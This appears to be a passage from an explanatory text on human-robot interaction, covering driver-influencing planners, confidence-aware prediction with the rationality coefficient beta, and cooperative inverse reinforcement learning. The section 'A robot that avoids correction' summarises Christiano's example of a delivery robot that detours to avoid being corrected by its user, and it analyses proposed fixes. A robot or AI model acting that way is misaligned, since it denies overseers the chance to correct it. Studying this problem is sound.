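The study had no comparison car that made no attempt to influence people, so some of the gain may come from practice at driving near another vehicle. The car also gave people nothing in return for slowing down, so they had good reason to look for a way past it. A car whose manoeuvres also help the other driver might keep its influence for longer.

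### Planning for people who learn

Sagheb and colleagues propose a model of the person with two levels of change. A person's action depends on the situation $s$ and on a current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The strategy changes in response to the machine according to a set of rules $\rho$, and the rules can change too:

$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t),\qquad z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\rho^t),\qquad \rho^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\rho^t).$$

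Here $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the actions of the person and the robot. A driver might at first slow down whenever the car merges in front, but after several merges start speeding up to block it. Earlier planners keep $\rho$ constant. The new planner can't observe $z$ or $\rho$, so it maintains probabilities for both. It also chooses each action partly for its effect on later encounters.

Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the old planner, another used the old planner with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the new planner. The car with the new planner held people back significantly more than the other two in both settings. It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants rated it the hardest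 to predict.

A second experiment made unpredictability an explicit goal. It used a drone whose path crossed that of people carrying blocks across a room. The drone's planner included a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its objective. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. Eleven people had 25 encounters with this drone and 25 with one that always gave way at the same distance. The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing out of people's way.

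Influence of this kind lasts because people can't work out what the machine will do. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such unpredictability narrows safety margins and reduces people's trust and comfort. Its controller tracks a driver's fast-changing strategy, which is the weight the driver currently puts on progress and on safety, and the driver's slow-changing belief about whether the robot is assertive or defensive. A driver who thinks the robot is defensive puts more weight on progress. The controller still predicts the driver's next action with a maximum-entropy model, but the weights now change with the driver's belief.

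Designers set how heavily the controller weights influence relative to transparency, which Mun and colleagues use as a stand-in for trustworthiness. They tested the controller on repeated merges in simulation, with human participants and on real vehicles. It performed the task about as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and users trusted it significantly more. In their real-vehicle example, the driver kept yielding over ten encounters, too few to show whether the influence would last through months of commuting.

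### Estimating how far to trust the model

A model of how people learn can be wrong too. A simpler safeguard is for the machine to check, while it operates, how well its model explains what people are doing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with the rationality coefficient β. They use the Boltzmann model, $P(u\mid x;\beta)\propto e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$, where $Q(x,u)$ is the value of action $u$ in state $x$. Researchers usually read β as a description of the person. Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in the model, because at β = 0 the modelled reward has no effect and every action is equally likely. The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action it observes:

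$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x;\beta')\,b(\beta')}.$$

In the merge, suppose the machine considers only two values, β = 1 for the fitted model and β = 0 for random choice, and starts at even odds between them. It pushes hard and the driver refuses. The fitted model gave this a probability of 4.7% and random choice gave it 50%, so belief in the model becomes

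$$\frac{0.5\times0.047}{0.5\times0.047+0.5\times0.5}=0.086,$$

or about 9%. The predicted chance that the driver will yield to another hard push falls from 73% to 54%. It would take four yields in a row to bring belief in the model back above one half.

Nudges provide much weaker evidence than waits, because the fitted model's predicted probability of 60% is close to the 50% of random choice. If a driver chose at random, it would typically take more than 100 nudges to reduce belief in the model from 50% to 10%. About four waits would be enough, because the model confidently predicts that drivers go after a wait.

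The starting belief also affects what the machine does after a refusal. With the payoffs used earlier, the machine pushes hard only if its belief in the model is above about 88%. If the belief starts at 95%, one refusal lowers it to 64%, and the machine goes back to nudging. If the belief starts at 99%, one refusal lowers it to 90%, and the machine pushes hard again.

A long run of successes has the same effect as an optimistic start. If the belief starts at even odds and the person yields to ten hard pushes, three refusals must follow before the belief falls below one half. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly back toward equality between observations, so that old evidence gradually loses its influence.

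To predict where a person walking through a room will be, the robot applies the action probabilities step by step. When β is high, the predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the goal. When β is low, they spread out in all directions, and the robot has to stay farther away. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any position where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It approximates the risk of a whole path by the risk at its most dangerous moment. This understates the total risk, so the planner replans often to compensate.

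If the person may have one of several goals, the robot can update the probabilities of β and the goal together. Its predictions are then confident when the person's movement fits one of the goals and cautious when it fits none. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this joint update.

The idea also works for neural networks that predict actions without a reward. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, take a network whose predictions are Gaussian and divide the covariance by β. At their lowest setting, β = 0.03, the predicted actions spread nearly six times as widely as at β = 1.

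### Tests with walkers and drivers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space. They compared a drone that updated β with two that kept it fixed, one at 10 (high confidence) and one at 0.05 (low confidence). When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, all three performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the updating drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, the three kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster.

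The walkers in these recordings could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't react. That assumption may be reasonable for a small drone meant to stay out of the way. At a merge, however, such a model can't account for a driver who brakes to let the car in, so the car's confidence in its predictions drops just when the driver is cooperating.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines β with a model in which people do react. The driver either follows, by responding to the car's plan, or leads, by expecting the car to respond. The car updates the probabilities of both roles and of β. A separate safety controller takes over if the driver could otherwise cause a collision. It guards only against actions the model considers likely when confidence is high, and against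 almost anything the driver could physically do when confidence is low.

The table shows results from a simulated roundabout. The distracted drivers held their controls constant whatever the car did, and the cooperative drivers behaved as the game model assumes. A lower override rate means the safety controller interrupted the car less often.

| What the safety controller guards against | Collisions with distracted drivers | Override rate with cooperative drivers |
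|---|---|---|
| Every possible action | 0% | 23.3 |
| Likely actions, reactive model without β | 25% | not reported |
| Likely actions, β with a model that ignores the car | not reported | 24.7 |
| Likely actions, reactive model with β | 0% | 4.7 |

With β, the car was as safe as one that guards against everything, but it interrupted itself only a fifth as often when drivers cooperated. Each figure comes from 20 encounters, so the 25% is five collisions, and zero collisions is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The distracted drivers were simulated, and real inattention may be harder to recognise.

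Nakamura and Bansal replayed two recorded traffic scenes in which their neural predictor was badly wrong. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane in front of a car travelling at 21 metres per second. With β, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped gently. Without β, it detected the danger two seconds later, 10 metres before the line, and crashed. The result was similar when a driver ran a stop sign. In both scenes, confidence recovered as the predictions began to match the driver's behaviour. The researchers chose scenes they expected the predictor to get wrong and tuned the minimum value of β by hand to make the car safe in them, so the results don't show how often the method would help.

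In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which a robot watching a pedestrian in a bookshop could notice that its model has failed. The robot expects the pedestrian to walk to the door and starts at even odds between β = 1 and β = 0. It needs at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, to become 90% sure that the model is wrong, depending on where the pedestrian starts. The robot can find out quickly in the open space near the door, where the pedestrian can walk directly away from the door. It takes longer in a cramped corner, because the few steps available are consistent with either explanation. It also takes longer if the robot starts with more trust in the model.

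These are the best cases, and a pedestrian whose movements are ambiguous would take longer to identify. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, so designers can't rely on the update alone to prevent a collision.

Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated worst-case times, which a planner can use to decide how long to prepare for more than one possibility. In a simulated left turn, an oncoming driver could either turn or go straight. When the car started with even odds on each and prepared for both for only a third of a second, the two cars overlapped by 0.76 metres on average at their closest. When it prepared for both until the worst-case time, they stayed 0.55 metres apart on average, and it ended up about twice as close to its goal as a car that prepared for both throughout.

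### Finding out why the model failed

A low β shows that the model explains behaviour badly, but not why. The driver who refused a hard push might have been looking at a phone, been too close to stop, or learned that the machine always brakes. Each of these would reduce β by the same amount. The machine should wait for a distracted driver and signal earlier to one who would otherwise be too close to stop, while predicting a driver who has learned that the machine always brakes requires a model of how drivers learn.

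Predicting that a person will choose at random is also not always cautious. In an open room, an even prediction covers every place the person might go, so the robot keeps clear of all of them. At the merge, the driver has only two actions, so an even prediction assumes the driver will yield half the time. After the refusal, the machine still predicts a 54% chance of yielding, even if the driver is looking at a phone and will never yield.

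Designers can reduce this problem by adding specific alternatives to the update. If the machine starts with equal probabilities for the fitted model, random choice and a driver who never yields, one refusal raises the probability of the driver who never yields to 65%. The predicted chance of yielding to another hard push is then 19%.

Gradual adaptation is harder to detect than a sudden refusal. If the share of drivers who yield to a nudge falls from 60% to 29%, it typically takes about 21 nudges before the machine assigns a 90% probability that random choice explains the drivers' responses better than the fitted model does. Even then, it predicts that about half will yield.

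The machine could instead revise the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues analyse an online version of the fitting loop, which adjusts the weights after each action. In the merge, with a step size of 0.1, one refused nudge moves the weights from −1.10 and −2.60 to −1.22 and −2.54. The predicted chance of yielding to the next nudge falls from 60% to 53%. The predicted chance of yielding when the machine waits also falls, from 10% to 8%, although the machine has no new data on waits.

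The speed of such updates depends on the initial weights. In one simulation, a robot that began by assuming a walker mostly wanted to avoid obstacles needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that she mostly wanted to reach her goal. From a different starting point, it could learn any of the other weights in under 2.2 seconds. Like refitting, online updates wrongly treat people's new beliefs about the machine as new preferences.

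### A robot that avoids correction

So far, the machine has revised its model of people but kept the same objective. A robot that serves a user might instead use its current estimate of the user's reward as its objective. In an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano argues that such a robot may try to avoid being corrected.

In his example, a robot has to deliver an item to the user's home or office. It is 60% sure that the user wants the item at home, so it adopts the reward function that gives 1 for a home delivery and 0 for an office delivery. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. On that route, the user will see the robot and say so if it is going to the wrong place.

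Suppose the robot could avoid the restaurant by a detour that reduces the reward by 0.1. If it predicts its own behaviour accurately, it assigns a 40% chance to the user redirecting it to the office, which its current reward function scores as 0. Passing the restaurant is therefore worth 0.6 and the detour 0.9, so it takes the detour. For the user, the detour is worth only 0.5, while passing the restaurant is worth 1 because the item is certain to reach the right place.

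Averaging the two reward functions does not solve the problem. A home delivery is then worth 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4. Passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the robot would still accept any detour around it with a penalty below 0.08. Averaging wrongly scores a future office delivery with today's probabilities, although the robot would make that delivery only after learning that the user wanted it.

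Christiano notes that simpler robots have other faults. A robot that ignores feedback will carry on to the wrong address even as the user protests, and will still take a detour if the user might switch it off. One that doesn't foresee changes in its own objective won't avoid the user, but won't seek the user's advice either, and in some cases it could go round in circles forever.

He offers two solutions. The first is for the robot to learn what the user thinks about its methods as well as its results. The user would probably say that the robot shouldn't hide to avoid being corrected, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where to deliver. The second is to give the robot a fixed objective, which is the user's reward as the robot would estimate it after all their interactions, including future ones. The robot can't yet evaluate this objective, and feedback changes only its beliefs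 about it. In the example, the robot would value passing the restaurant at 1 and the detour at 0.5, as the user does.

Christiano finds the second solution more intuitively appealing, but harder to apply when the robot can't calculate the necessary probabilities. The first seems more ad hoc, but suits robots with limited memory and computing power. He doesn't think the problem is a serious obstacle to building machines that learn what people value.

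### People who teach

A robot designed to seek correction still has to interpret what people do, and people may act differently once they know it is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn. The robot's objective is fixed but unknown to it, as in Christiano's second solution.

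Standard IRL assumes that people act as they would if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that people can sometimes teach a robot that makes this assumption better by acting differently. In their example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

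Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 in the demonstration by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The same thing happens with a robot that uses maximum-entropy IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated people who steered a robot around a grid and chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

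$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\|\mu_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ is now the list of true weights, $\phi(\tau)$ the features of the path, $\mu_\theta$ the moments that the robot would expect under those weights, and $\eta$ the importance of teaching. Someone who ignored the robot went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. A teacher also visited the second most rewarding place, so the robot learned about both. Over 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching gave significantly better results on every measure.

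The robot learned best when it modelled people's actions as moderately random. If it modelled them as completely random, it learned nothing from them, and if it modelled them as perfect, many different rewards led to the same path, so it couldn't tell those rewards apart.

Teaching helps a robot learn what people want, but it can mislead an analyst who is fitting a response model. People may take detours to teach the robot, and a model fitted to those lessons will predict the same detours in ordinary use, when people have no reason to take them.

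A robot can also account for people's attempts to teach it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) assume that people choose actions by the exponential formula, but that an action's value includes its effect on what the robot believes. The robot interprets people's actions using the same assumption. In one example, it wrongly believes that a cook is making salad, and the cook waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so the robot infers that the cook is making soup.

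In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, teams of this kind cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for teams in which the person ignored the robot's beliefs and the robot used standard IRL. With much noisier people (β = 1), the rates were 29% and 24%. The simulated people behaved as the robot expected in both kinds of team, so the comparison does not show what happens when the robot expects teaching but the person isn't teaching. For example, if a cook waits because the phone rang, the robot might wrongly infer that the cook wants to make soup.

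The person and the robot also need to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The person could even press red to ask for the blue object, as long as both expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' optimal solution similarly assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which they acknowledge is infeasible in practice.

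At the merge, the driver and the machine have different rewards, so a driver who knows that the machine is learning may have reason to mislead it. Refusing a nudge gives the driver 0.41 units less reward than yielding, and the driver's reward is 1.8 units lower on average when the machine nudges instead of waiting. A commuter who meets the same machine every day therefore gains by refusing if that has more than a 23% chance of turning one future nudge into a wait. An analyst who treats these refusals as ordinary choices will conclude that drivers mind conflicts less than they do.
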